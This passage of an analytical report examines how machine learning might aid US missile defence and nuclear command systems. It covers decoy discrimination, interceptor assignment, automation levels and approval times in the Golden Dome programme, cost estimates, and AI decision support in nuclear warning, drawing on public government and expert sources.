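Learned models could pick out a faint vehicle against warm clouds, match detections to tracks in a crowded scene, or recognise from the first seconds of a turn which manoeuvre has begun. As with radios, they should be compared with a strong baseline, in this case the full set of conventional filters. A learned predictor must also give a reliable estimate of its own error, because commanders need it to judge whether a track is good enough to fire on. The Kalman filter produces such an estimate automatically.

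Companies are working on such models. The SMD Symposium's *Tech Track Agenda* (2026) lists an August talk from Northrop Grumman on using machine learning to steer radar beams and one from the consultancy Booz on "AI-native sensors" for hypersonic tracking. These titles are evidence of research interest but not of performance.

Training data are only now becoming available. The Missile Defense Agency (MDA), which develops most US missile defences, gathered hypersonic measurements throughout fiscal year 2025 to improve its tracking algorithms, according to *Missile Defense System (MDS)* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. In March 2025 the MDA and the Navy used the Aegis ship-based defence system to track a manoeuvring hypersonic target and simulate an interception.

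Protecting the United States itself is further off. The Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), records Marc Berkowitz, an assistant secretary of defense, telling senators in April 2026 that the country had no defence against hypersonic weapons. The MDA plans to fly a glide vehicle up the East Coast in fiscal 2027 and track it by combining data from several elevated sensors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Defense Agency Plans Counter-Hypersonic Test in Fiscal 2027*. *Can DOD's Ambitious New Missile-Threat Tracking System Deliver?* (2026), from the congressional audit office GAO, found the planned low-orbit tracking satellites behind schedule and over their first cost estimates.

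### Discrimination as classification

Discrimination means telling a warhead from decoys, debris and rocket parts. A classifier receives features of each tracked object, such as its infrared brightness, the strength of its radar echo and how both change as it spins. The classifier estimates the probability that the object is a warhead, and the defence engages every object whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

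A classifier can distinguish warheads from decoys only if their measurements differ. If an attack contains nine decoys for every warhead, the odds that a random object is a warhead are 1 to 9. A measurement multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often warheads produce that measurement as decoys do. A ratio of 9 raises the odds to 1 to 1, or a 50% probability. If warheads and decoys produce the measurement equally often, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%, whatever algorithm processes the data. Machine learning can help by finding subtle differences that engineers overlooked.

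Air slows a light balloon much more than a heavy warhead. This is the most useful difference between them, but it disappears in the vacuum of space, where both follow the same path. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by physicists and engineers, explains how an attacker could exploit this. A warhead is only about a metre long, and light metal-coated balloons can imitate its appearance to radar, infrared and visible-light sensors.

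An attacker does not need perfect copies of the warhead. The study describes releasing objects that all look different, or enclosing the warhead in a balloon to change its appearance. This would be especially difficult for a learned classifier, because the real warhead would no longer resemble the training examples labelled "warhead". The atmosphere eventually separates light objects from heavy ones, but this leaves less than a minute to respond, and only defences close to the target can use this separation.

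Each homeland interceptor carries a kill vehicle, which separates from the rocket and steers into the target. According to the study, the vehicle's infrared sensor first detects the warhead and nearby objects as points of light about a minute before impact and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds. The interceptors therefore rely heavily on ground radars to tell the warhead from the other objects. Existing kill vehicles can receive only limited radar data after separation, although the next model should be able to receive more.

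Present methods rely heavily on information that engineers load beforehand. The kill vehicle's computer compares infrared readings with stored descriptions of the expected warhead. By 2019, the MDA had delivered software changes that included updates to "threat databases", according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. A learned classifier would instead need good examples to train on.

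### Ten warheads and ninety decoys

Suppose an attacker sends 10 warheads and 90 decoys. The classifier recognises 90% of warheads and flags 10% of decoys as warheads, so the defence engages 9 warheads and 9 decoys. It fires two interceptors at each object, or 36 in total.

If each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target, and the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. On average, the defence destroys 9 × 0.91, or about 8.2, warheads and about 1.8 get through. One of those is the warhead the classifier missed, and the other 0.8 comes from interceptor failures.

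| Case | Warheads engaged | Decoys engaged | Interceptors fired | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 10% false positives | 9 | 9 | 36 | 1.8 |
| 90% detection, 50% false positives | 9 | 45 | 108 | 1.8 |
| Same classifier, only 44 interceptors | 3.7 | 18.3 | 44 | 6.7 |
| No classifier, engage every object | 10 | 90 | 200 | 0.9 |

With false positives at 50%, the defence needs 108 interceptors to achieve the same result. The United States has 44 interceptors for homeland defence. If it fired all of them in pairs at objects chosen at random from those the classifier flagged, it would reach fewer than four of the ten warheads. With unlimited interceptors, the defence would do best to ignore the classifier and fire at everything. Good discrimination is therefore valuable mainly because it saves interceptors, and how a defence should allocate them is a separate problem.

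The example makes two assumptions that favour the defence. It treats the two shots as independent, but the American Physical Society points out that extra interceptors don't help if they share a design flaw. If both shots always succeeded or failed together, 3.7 warheads would get through instead of 1.8. The example also assumes two shots per object, but according to the study, operators would probably fire four or five at each object they cannot identify. At four shots each, 11 credible objects would use up the whole stock.

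### Why training data are scarce

Flight tests produce very few examples. The American Physical Society counts 20 intercept tests of the homeland system since 1999, each costing $200 million to $300 million. To establish with 95% confidence that a classifier recognises more than 90% of warheads, it would have to identify 29 in a row correctly, even if all the tests were equally realistic.

According to one study, the interceptor tests up to 2021 did not include complex countermeasures. When testers did use decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor in advance to use that difference. A model trained on these flights could score perfectly on them by relying on brightness, but a competent attacker would not make decoys so easy to distinguish that way.

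The most useful examples would be recordings of other countries' real warheads and decoys, which those countries keep secret. US intelligence agencies collect what they can, but the study found that they struggled to give the MDA timely and detailed information. Combat provides some data. DOT&E reports that the MDA has analysed recent Iranian missile attacks in depth and used the results to improve its software. However, most of this data comes from shorter-range missiles and may not show what an intercontinental missile would release in space.

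Simulation can supply millions of labelled objects, but they are only as realistic as the threat models behind them. DOT&E warns that adversaries develop threats faster than the MDA develops flight-test targets and detailed threat models. Independent experts have approved more of the agency's models than before, but DOT&E still finds significant gaps, including in models of debris from interceptions. In fiscal 2024, the MDA also stopped funding a digital simulation of the whole defence system, although DOT&E considers such a tool necessary for a full assessment.

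DOT&E recommends "parametric" threats, whose characteristics testers can vary systematically. This would suit machine learning, since a classifier trained on a wide range of shapes, temperatures and spin rates is less likely to depend on one accidental detail. Parametric threats still would not cover a design that nobody had imagined.

An attacker that suspects a classifier relies on a particular feature can also change its decoys or warheads to remove the difference. The American Physical Society notes that a country could test some countermeasures adequately on the ground, where nobody else would observe them. The defence might therefore not collect realistic examples until the attack itself.

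### What the Missile Defense Agency has said about AI

In public statements, the MDA describes broad ambitions for AI but gives little detail about using it to distinguish warheads from decoys. Collins (2026), the agency's director, told a House subcommittee in April that it was embedding AI and machine learning "across the kill web", the network that connects sensors, commanders and weapons. He said this would help make better use of weapons and resources against large raids, but did not claim that AI could recognise warheads among decoys.

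Collins's clearest example of progress in recognition was Advanced Object Classification, an upgrade to the early-warning radar at Clear, Alaska. He said it was "a huge success" in a summer 2025 test, and the agency was arranging a contract to extend it to all the upgraded early-warning radars. He gave no error rates and did not describe the software as AI. The radars are also used for nuclear warning.

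The Missile Defense Agency's fiscal 2027 budget papers set out an AI strategy that includes sensor algorithms, according to Inside Defense's *MDA seeking enterprise-wide AI transformation spanning sensors to decision-making*. ExecutiveGov reported that a previous director, Jon Hill, was already exploring AI to detect and track targets. General Michael Guetlein, who manages Golden Dome, told senators in April 2026 that AI would help process more data and produce "a better fire control solution" (a better calculation of when and where to fire).

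Contractors make more specific claims. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) describes using AI to speed up the design of the Next Generation Interceptor and to generate tests for its software. Both uses occur during development, when engineers can check the output before anything flies. The company also hopes the interceptor will eventually refine its guidance algorithms from flight data. Interceptors fly so rarely that there would be little data to learn from, and each change would need new testing.

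Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* claims that machine learning built into the Aegis system continually improves its detection and tracking of threats. The new threats it describes are drones and advanced cruise missiles, which fly through the atmosphere. Success against them would not show that the software could identify a warhead among decoy balloons in space.

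### The test record of US homeland interceptors

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the system that protects the United States from intercontinental missiles, has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. The American Physical Society counts 20 intercept tests, of which 11 destroyed the target, a success rate of 55%. Even if all 20 tests had repeated the same experiment, that result would fit a true rate anywhere from about 32% to 77%. But the tests involved different kill vehicles and conditions, so the average is a poor guide to how the present interceptors would perform.

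The test conditions favoured the defence. The study reports that only two tests used a target with the range of an intercontinental missile. For every successful test, planners chose a time when sunlight would make the target bright against a dark background. They tested a salvo only once, with two interceptors, and never tried the system against several attacking missiles at once. A more realistic test would also keep the launch time secret from the crews.

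DOT&E's latest annual results, for fiscal 2025, list no live GMD interception. In June 2025 the new Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile and sent the data to GMD, which simulated an interception. This tested the radar and the data link but could not show whether a kill vehicle would choose and hit the right object. Collins's April 2026 statement mentions no later GMD intercept test. The agency plans to fly two new kill vehicles in 2028 and complete Next Generation Interceptors in 2029, with delivery in 2030.

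DOT&E nevertheless credits GMD with a demonstrated capability against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, if all its supporting sensors are available. This is an achievement, since people once doubted that an interceptor could hit a warhead in space at all. DOT&E's assessment does not extend to complex decoys or a large attack.

### The physicists' study and its critics

The American Physical Society published its study in 2022 and revised it in February 2025. Specialists from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories and from two organisations that favour arms control helped write it. The study examined whether the United States could stop either one North Korean intercontinental missile or ten fired in quick succession. It left out Russian and Chinese forces and multiple or manoeuvring warheads, so it examined a relatively easy version of the problem.

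They concluded that US capabilities were low and would probably remain low for 15 years. Discrimination was central to that judgement. They thought new interceptors might fix faults in the old ones, but expected the problem of decoys to remain unsolved. According to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022), the MDA disputed the 2022 edition's finding that no system had proved effective against realistic threats.

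Supporters of a larger defence largely agree that the present one is inadequate. Berkowitz described it as a single layer designed for a small North Korean attack. They disagree with the physicists about what newer technology can change. Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* argues that cheaper launches and advances in sensors, computing and AI have made a layered shield far more feasible than it was in the 1980s. AFPC's *Defense Dossier* (2025) says that the technical question is settled and only the decision to build remains. Guetlein similarly told the Senate that the greatest challenge was organisational.

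One of their proposals would avoid the decoy problem by destroying missiles in the boost phase, before they release anything. According to the American Physical Society, that phase lasts only three to five minutes in current missiles, even less than Blair's estimate. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so only a few would be close enough to intercept a missile at any moment. The society calculates that stopping one solid-fuel North Korean missile would require at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit, and stopping ten about 16,000, even if the defence fired almost automatically.

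Supporters also cite combat results. Collins credits US systems with saving thousands of lives during recent Iranian attacks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that neither those results nor Israel's success against short-range rockets is evidence that a national shield would work. The critics have the stronger argument on distinguishing warheads from decoys in space, because no known combat has involved intercontinental missiles with realistic decoys. However, the United States has shown in combat that it can connect different radars and interceptors, which any larger system would also require.

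The dispute is partly about what counts as success. The physicists argue that a defence against nuclear missiles is decisive only if it is nearly perfect, since one warhead could kill a million people. Berkowitz argues that several layers of defence would complicate an attacker's planning and limit the damage if deterrence failed. A defence that stops 8.2 of 10 warheads, as in the example above, fails the physicists' standard but may be worth having by Berkowitz's. The physicists acknowledge that a limited defence might have value for deterrence, but they leave that question aside.

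The most promising technical approach is to collect more kinds of data for longer. In 2012, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended that a redesigned system observe the same objects with high-resolution radar and infrared sensors at once and combine the results. Machine learning could plausibly help combine them, because a decoy that resembles a warhead on one measurement may not resemble it on several over many minutes. The MDA plans to launch two prototype Discriminating Space Sensor satellites in 2029 to track missiles throughout their flight and distinguish lethal objects from harmless ones. The government cancelled an earlier satellite project in 2013, partly because its sensors would have been too far away to provide useful data for discrimination. A convincing test of the new satellites would need realistic decoys whose characteristics the software's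 developers did not know beforehand.

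## Automated assignment of interceptors and the Golden Dome programme

A missile defence system tracks incoming objects, estimates which of them are warheads, and then selects which interceptors to fire at which objects. Engineers call this last step weapon-target assignment. It is the core of battle management, which also includes combining sensor tracks. Computers do the calculation well, so the harder questions are whether the input information is correct and how much of the decision people keep.

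### Dividing interceptors among targets

The software looks for the assignment that makes the expected loss, L, as small as possible:

L = Σᵢ Vᵢ Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ)

Vᵢ is the value at stake if target i gets through, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that interceptor j would destroy it. xᵢⱼ is 1 if the software assigns interceptor j to target i, and 0 otherwise. Π multiplies the miss probabilities of the interceptors assigned to each target, which assumes they succeed or fail independently. Σ adds the results for all targets. The main constraint is that each interceptor can go to only one target.

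V is the probability that an object is a warhead multiplied by the importance of the place it is heading for. For example, an object with a 50% chance of being a warhead, heading for a place with an importance of 20, has a V of 10.

Suppose object A is worth 10, object B is worth 4, and the defence has three interceptors that each have a 0.7 chance of destroying their target.

| Shots at A | Shots at B | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Total |
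|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 | 4 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.36 | 3.36 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 0.11 | 10.11 |

The best allocation is two shots at A and one at B. The software can find this without trying every row, because each further shot at the same object reduces the expected loss by less. The first shot at A reduces it by 7, the second by 2.1 and the third by only 0.63, while the first shot at B reduces it by 2.8. If the software chooses the largest available reduction each time, it assigns the first shot to A, the second to B and the third to A.

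This shortcut always works when the interceptors are interchangeable, but it can fail when they differ, for instance when a ship can reach some targets and a land battery can reach others. As with satellite channels, a large attack then involves far too many combinations to check one by one, but ordinary approximations usually come close to the best answer. A learned model might find a good assignment faster, but machine learning is probably more useful for estimating V and p.

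If the defence has time to fire one interceptor at each object, observe the results and then fire the third at the more valuable survivor, the expected loss falls from 2.1 to about 1.5. Both first shots hit in 49% of cases, which leaves the third interceptor available.

The software can save interceptors for later waves by applying a penalty for each one it uses. With a penalty of 2.5, the second shot at A is no longer worthwhile, so the software saves that interceptor. Cost is a similar problem. General Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told senators that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats cannot work in the long term, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*.

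### When the inputs are wrong

If the classifier swaps the labels of A and B, the software fires two interceptors at the object worth 4 and one at the object worth 10. The true expected loss is then 4 × 0.09 + 10 × 0.3, or 3.36, which is 60% higher than the 2.1 expected with correct labels. The operator's screen would still show 2.1, because the software calculates the loss from the labels it received. A better optimiser would not help, because this assignment is already the best one for those labels.

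A wrong kill probability, by contrast, can leave the software recommending the right shots but give commanders far too much confidence in the result. In this example, two shots at A and one at B remains the best choice for any kill probability above about 0.37, but if the true figure is 0.5 rather than 0.7, the expected loss is 4.5 instead of 2.1.

The values are partly political, because somebody has to decide before an attack how much a city is worth compared with a missile field or a command post. In December 2025 Senator Angus King, the senior minority member of the Senate panel that oversees missile defence, said that nobody had told him which parts of the country Golden Dome would protect or how officials would decide, among other basic facts, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome’s attributes*.

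Golden Dome's planners want to assign interceptors across the whole country rather than battery by battery. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who commands the task force preparing the system for operations, called the idea "any sensor, best shooter" in Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*. Coordination can reduce losses. Suppose two batteries face two warheads worth 10 each, and each battery has one interceptor with a 70% chance of destroying its target. The expected loss is 10.9 if both fire at the same warhead, but 6 if they take one each. But every battery then relies on the same labels. Separate radars may make different mistakes, whereas one error in a shared picture can misdirect interceptors everywhere.

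### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic firing

Aegis defends ships and some sites on land, and Patriot is the Army's mobile system against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. Both have long let their crews choose among several levels of automation. The details differ, and Aegis has more than one intermediate setting, but the main modes work roughly as follows.

| Mode | What the software does | What the operator does | Human role |
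|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays tracks and calculates whether an interceptor can reach them | Chooses a target and orders the shot | In the loop |
| Semi-automatic | Ranks threats, proposes an assignment and prepares the shot | Approves or rejects the engagement | In the loop |
| Automatic | Engages tracks that meet preset conditions | Watches and can stop an engagement | On the loop |

If the operator does nothing, the interceptor launches in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode, although people sometimes describe both as "supervised".

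Automatic firing still depends on human decisions, but people make most of them in advance. A commander decides when to switch the mode on, and officers set the conditions for firing, such as a track's speed, height and direction. Deciding in advance suits a mass attack, when a crew could not approve every shot in time. It is riskier when the sky also contains friendly or civilian aircraft, which crews of both systems have shot down by mistake.

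These modes matter for Golden Dome because its first version will rely heavily on existing weapons. The Congressional Research Service says the system may include Aegis, Patriot, the homeland interceptors in Alaska and California, and the Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), a mobile system against short- to intermediate-range missiles. The Army is also replacing the separate command software in Patriot and THAAD units with a common one, the Integrated Battle Command System, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army and the Golden Dome Program* (2026). Common software allows wider coordination but does not determine which mode the crews will use.

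### The time available in the boost phase

Human approval would be hardest to fit in for orbital interceptors that attack missiles in the boost phase. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, gives this phase three to five minutes, in a passage that TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes at length. The time for approval is whatever remains after the other steps:

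approval time = boost time − detection and tracking − calculation and transmission − interceptor flight

In a hypothetical example using round numbers, satellites need 45 seconds to detect a launch and establish a track, the network needs 10 seconds to calculate and transmit an assignment, and the interceptor averages 6 kilometres per second. An interceptor 600 kilometres away needs 100 seconds to arrive. This leaves 25 seconds for approval if the missile burns for three minutes, or 145 seconds if it burns for five.

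Putting more satellites in orbit allows a longer pause for people to decide, because one is always closer to the launch site. A longer pause shortens each satellite's reach, and the area it can cover shrinks roughly with the square of that reach, so the number of satellites needed rises quickly. The table compares each constellation with one that allows no pause.

| Pause for approval | Reach, three-minute boost | Satellites needed | Reach, five-minute boost | Satellites needed |
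|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 km | 1 × | 1,470 km | 1 × |
| 30 seconds | 570 km | 1.7 × | 1,290 km | 1.3 × |
| 60 seconds | 390 km | 3.7 × | 1,110 km | 1.8 × |

The CBO likewise lists how quickly interceptors can launch as one of the main influences on constellation size. In its example, engaging ten intercontinental missiles at once requires 7,800 interceptors in orbit. The American Physical Society estimated about 16,000 for ten solid-fuel North Korean missiles, assuming almost automatic firing. The difference shows how much such totals depend on the assumptions. At the CBO's average of $22 million per satellite, there is a strong financial reason to shorten or remove the pause before launch.

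A person could do little more in 25 seconds than check that the system is working and that nobody has announced a launch from that site. A three-minute boost phase ends before the warning officers in Blair's timeline must state their confidence in an attack, and long before ground radars can confirm the attack. The interceptors would therefore often have to fire on infrared evidence alone.

Identifying the target would also be hard. A rocket carrying a satellite into orbit looks much like a long-range missile early in its flight, and its destination becomes clear only as the engines finish burning. A mistaken shot could destroy another country's civilian rocket, a much more serious error than wasting an interceptor on a balloon.

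Commanders could deal with the shortage of time by approving interceptions in advance. During a crisis, for example, they could switch on automatic firing for a limited period against missiles launched from specified areas. A person would still have authorised the use of force, but before the launch that triggered it.

Crews have much more time in midcourse than in the boost phase, because a warhead from a distant country coasts for about 20 minutes. That is long enough to examine a proposed assignment, reject it and perhaps fire a second round. A single level of automation for all of Golden Dome would therefore make little sense, as it would be either too slow for the boost phase or needlessly hasty for midcourse.

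### Command software and its tests

President Trump ordered Golden Dome in January 2025, and the Pentagon has not published its design. Guetlein has called the command-and-control network the system's "secret sauce", and his office has set up a consortium of nine companies to guide the network's development, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

The programme's first two large tests checked this software, one of them in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, said the tests examined new links between sensors and weapons, and that planners wanted to strain the test ranges more than ever before. Companies came to watch, including some whose products are not part of any established military programme. Gibson promised "bigger and more complex" tests over the following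 year.

By November the office had run the command system through multiple tests, and its deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the system had "passed with flying colors". DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) adds that details of the tests have been hard to obtain. Neither article gives the number of targets, the pass mark or the share of correct assignments, or reports whether the targets released decoys.

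The tests are reasonable evidence that the programme can connect equipment that did not previously work together, though this evidence comes from officials whose programme depends on success. The public evidence from the tests does not show that the software assigns interceptors well when its information is wrong. A useful test would give the software some mislabelled objects without warning the crews, then measure how many real warheads got through.

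Congressional appropriators directed the programme office to provide a master test plan for flight, ground and cyber tests, a system architecture and a detailed spending plan, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on Golden Dome Funds*. Cyber tests matter because a network that connects every battery also gives an intruder more to attack. Rafferty's task force expects to have initial cyber protection by the end of 2026, including software that passively monitors for unusual activity.

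### The 2028 and 2035 stages

In September 2026, Guetlein described two stages of the programme, El Cronista reports. "Epic 1", due by 2028, should deter an attack by a "rogue nation" or a "decapitation" strike, which aims to kill a country's leaders or cut them off before they can respond. It will mostly use weapons the Pentagon already owns. "Epic 2", due in 2035, would add technology that is not ready yet, including directed-energy weapons and new sensors.

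A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the first stage should reach initial operational capability by the summer of 2028. Guetlein has not disclosed its design, but Defense Daily makes an informed guess that it could consist of the existing homeland interceptors with a few changes, some Patriot and THAAD batteries, and extra protection for Washington and US Strategic Command. Such a system would be far smaller than the one Trump described in May 2025, which he said would stop close to 100% of missiles and be ready within three years.

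The first operational site is Fort Story in Virginia, which Guetlein announced in August. The Army has also chosen a battalion-sized unit for experiments and tests. It has not identified the unit or its weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Orbital interceptors will come later, if at all. The Space Force awarded twelve companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to develop prototypes. They include SpaceX, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and the defence start-up Anduril. The companies must pass four stages: testing components on the ground, building a prototype that can go into space, proving that it works there, and proving that it works with the rest of Golden Dome. All twelve had passed the first stage by August 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Gen. Guetlein*. Guetlein will decide about production only after the fourth.

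ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* reports that the first prototype flights are planned for 2027, a final test against a missile in flight for 2029, and the first purchases for 2030 at the earliest. On that schedule, the 2028 system will have no production interceptors in orbit, and its operators will not yet face the 25-second problem.

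A lack of funding may delay all of this. Golden Dome has relied mainly on nearly $25 billion from a one-off budget law passed in 2025. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion through another such law and only $398 million through the regular budget. In August, Guetlein warned that the programme would have to stop without further funds, according to Defense Daily's *Without Reconciliation, ‘There Is No Golden Dome Because There Is No Funding’* (2026). Holmes was less concerned in November, saying that the office had already committed all its existing money to contracts. The Senate's defence spending bill would add $9.4 billion to the regular budget. But by the end of November, Republican lawmakers thought another one-off law was becoming less likely, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

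### Why the cost estimates differ

The programme office puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates it at $1.2 trillion. The two figures cover different periods and probably very different systems.

| | Programme office | Congressional Budget Office |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | $185 billion | $1.2 trillion, in 2026 dollars |
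| Period | Through delivery in 2035 | 20 years |
| System | Its own undisclosed design | A notional design with the capabilities in the president's order |
| Orbital interceptors | Number undisclosed, no decision on production | 7,800 in orbit at a time |
| Operating costs | Extent unclear | Included |

The CBO had to create its own design because the Pentagon had not released one. The design has four layers of interceptors: one in orbit, two on the surface that each protect a wide area, and a set of regional defences. The orbital layer would cost $743 billion. Its satellites would orbit so low that air resistance would bring them down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in place for 20 years would take roughly 30,000. Cheaper launches would not change the total much, since the CBO already assumes low launch prices and launches account for less than 5% of the layer's cost.

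Orbital interceptors explain only part of the difference. Without them, the CBO's system would still cost about $450 billion, more than twice the official figure. The CBO suggests that the Pentagon may be planning a smaller system, paying for part of it from other budgets, or both.

The Army's budget request makes the second explanation plausible. For fiscal 2027, the Army requested $11.4 billion for THAAD and $12.2 billion for Patriot interceptors, separate from the $17.5 billion requested for the Golden Dome fund. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon could use these weapons at home or abroad, so it is unclear how much of their cost belongs to Golden Dome.

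Guetlein rejects the larger estimate. Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) quotes his complaint, in testimony, that outside groups take the cost of an older system and "multiply it out". He later said the CBO was "not estimating what I'm building", according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. He is right, as the CBO acknowledges. But his office had declined the CBO's repeated requests for a briefing, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Declined To Brief CBO On Golden Dome*, so outsiders could hardly have estimated the real design.

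The CBO designed the orbital layer of its $1.2 trillion system to counter ten missiles from a regional adversary such as North Korea, and it expects that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with their current forces. The $185 billion estimate may prove accurate for what the Pentagon builds, but it is not a credible price for the near-complete protection that Trump promised.

### Who would approve an engagement

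Officials have described Golden Dome as automated without explaining what that means for the decision to fire. Gen. Michael Guetlein called it "layered, integrated, and automated" at an event in April 2026, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, listed AI among the technologies it would use (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). In September, senior military leaders saw a key role for AI in speeding up decisions, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

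All of these descriptions would fit either semi-automatic firing, in which software proposes an assignment within a second and a person approves it, or a fully automatic mode. Neither Guetlein's phrase nor Michael's includes a promise that a person will authorise each shot. General US rules on autonomous weapons would apply, but they allow some defensive systems to fire under human supervision.

Hardware specifications may partly determine whether a commander has time to approve an interception, before anyone debates the question. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a contract notice with figures for the orbital interceptors' speed, interception time and altitude, according to The Spokesman-Review. Once engineers have designed an interceptor and a constellation around such figures, a commander cannot add a minute for approval without losing targets. Companies could therefore build a system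 that works only in a fully automatic mode without having campaigned for one.

US Northern Command, which defends the homeland, established Joint Task Force-Gold in January 2026 under the general who also commands the Army's space and missile defence forces. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey held both posts at first, and Rafferty held them by October. Guetlein manages the programme and reports to the deputy secretary of defense, but the Army command is the operational lead, in support of Northern Command.

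Authority to fire most likely runs through Northern Command, although the Congressional Research Service does not identify the officer who would approve an engagement. Classified rules may name that officer, who may differ between a Patriot battery, the interceptors in Alaska and a weapon in orbit. In a later report, dated 4 November, the Service noted that lawmakers could use defence legislation to decide how far the project goes, according to El Cronista. They could also use that legislation to require the Pentagon to state who approves a shot in each layer and when automatic firing is allowed.

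Such a requirement would also have to cover a loss of communications. In the CBO's notional design, each layer could keep operating by itself if an attack cut it off from national command. Someone in that layer would then need authority to fire without asking, or would need to have already switched on an automatic mode.

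## AI in attack warning and nuclear decision support

Missile defence planners may let software fire some interceptors by itself, but US officials rule out letting it launch nuclear weapons. They propose using AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to tell leaders what is happening, draft their options, transmit their orders and keep the equipment running. An error in these tasks could still lead to a launch.

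### Six uses and their distance from a launch

| Use | Input | Output | Distance from the launch decision | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining sensor data | Satellite, radar and intelligence readings | One picture of objects and threats | Close: it shapes how confident warning officers are | Fixed rules in service, one newer tool at NORAD, others in development |
| Detecting anomalies | Sensor readings, network traffic | A flag on abnormal data or equipment | Close when it concerns a warning | Some work on network security |
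| Predicting an adversary's action | Intelligence on forces and leaders | Likely next moves, with probabilities | Before any warning, but it could start a crisis | Official interest and outside inference |
| Adapting plans | The president's aim, available forces, targets | Draft strike options | Very close: the president chooses from them | A stated goal |
| Routing messages | Condition of each communications link | A path for each message | Mostly after the decision | An Air Force general's proposal |
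| Maintenance | Repair records, equipment readings | Forecasts of breakdowns | Far | Reported use, and an Air Force request for missile data |

Fusion, or combining sensor data, is the most advanced of the six. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, explain that warning systems use fixed rules to identify a launch and its path, and people then check the result. A newer NORAD tool called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that used to stay in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner count Pathfinder as part of early warning, but it is unclear how much it contributes to judging a missile attack.

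Two other projects are at an earlier stage. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that finds connections between satellite, radar and intelligence data. Any such software needs a way to weight each source by its reliability. Hays points out that an alert from the nuclear-certified infrared satellites might be enough to wake the president, but nobody has settled how much weight to give newer, uncertified sensors.

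Anomaly detection identifies data that depart from the normal pattern, such as readings from a failing sensor or an intruder's network traffic. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp cite cybersecurity as an area where AI work on NC3 continues, although they think nuclear uses of AI are currently a low priority for the Pentagon. A real nuclear attack would also produce abnormal data, so warning software that hides suspicious readings could hide the attack. Flagging those readings and leaving them on the screen would be safer.

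Prediction has the weakest data behind it, since no government has records of an enemy deciding to start a nuclear war. The New Republic article *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* infers from contracts and commanders' remarks that AI is entering systems that predict a nuclear launch so that US forces can prevent it. Officials have not confirmed this. If the inference is right, a wrong prediction could prompt a US attack on missiles that nobody was about to fire.

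Software that adapts plans would be used immediately before the decision, to help draft the options a president sees. The president would not see the options it left out.

Message routing matters mainly after the decision is made. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, wants AI to find the fastest and most secure path for an order, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). He argued that a human operator could not tell which of many paths an opponent had compromised. Hays writes that the Evolved Strategic Satcom satellites are designed so that AI can be added later. He also warns that automatic rerouting during a crisis could accidentally cut a key official out of the discussion.

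Maintenance is the use of AI that carries the least risk. The Air Force wants one AI interface for Minuteman III missile data now held in 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*. That project concerns the missiles rather than NC3, but Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance among existing uses in NC3. Engineers can compare thousands of forecasts with actual breakdowns, which gives them far better evidence of how well the AI works than anyone can have for attack warning.

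### What US Strategic Command has said

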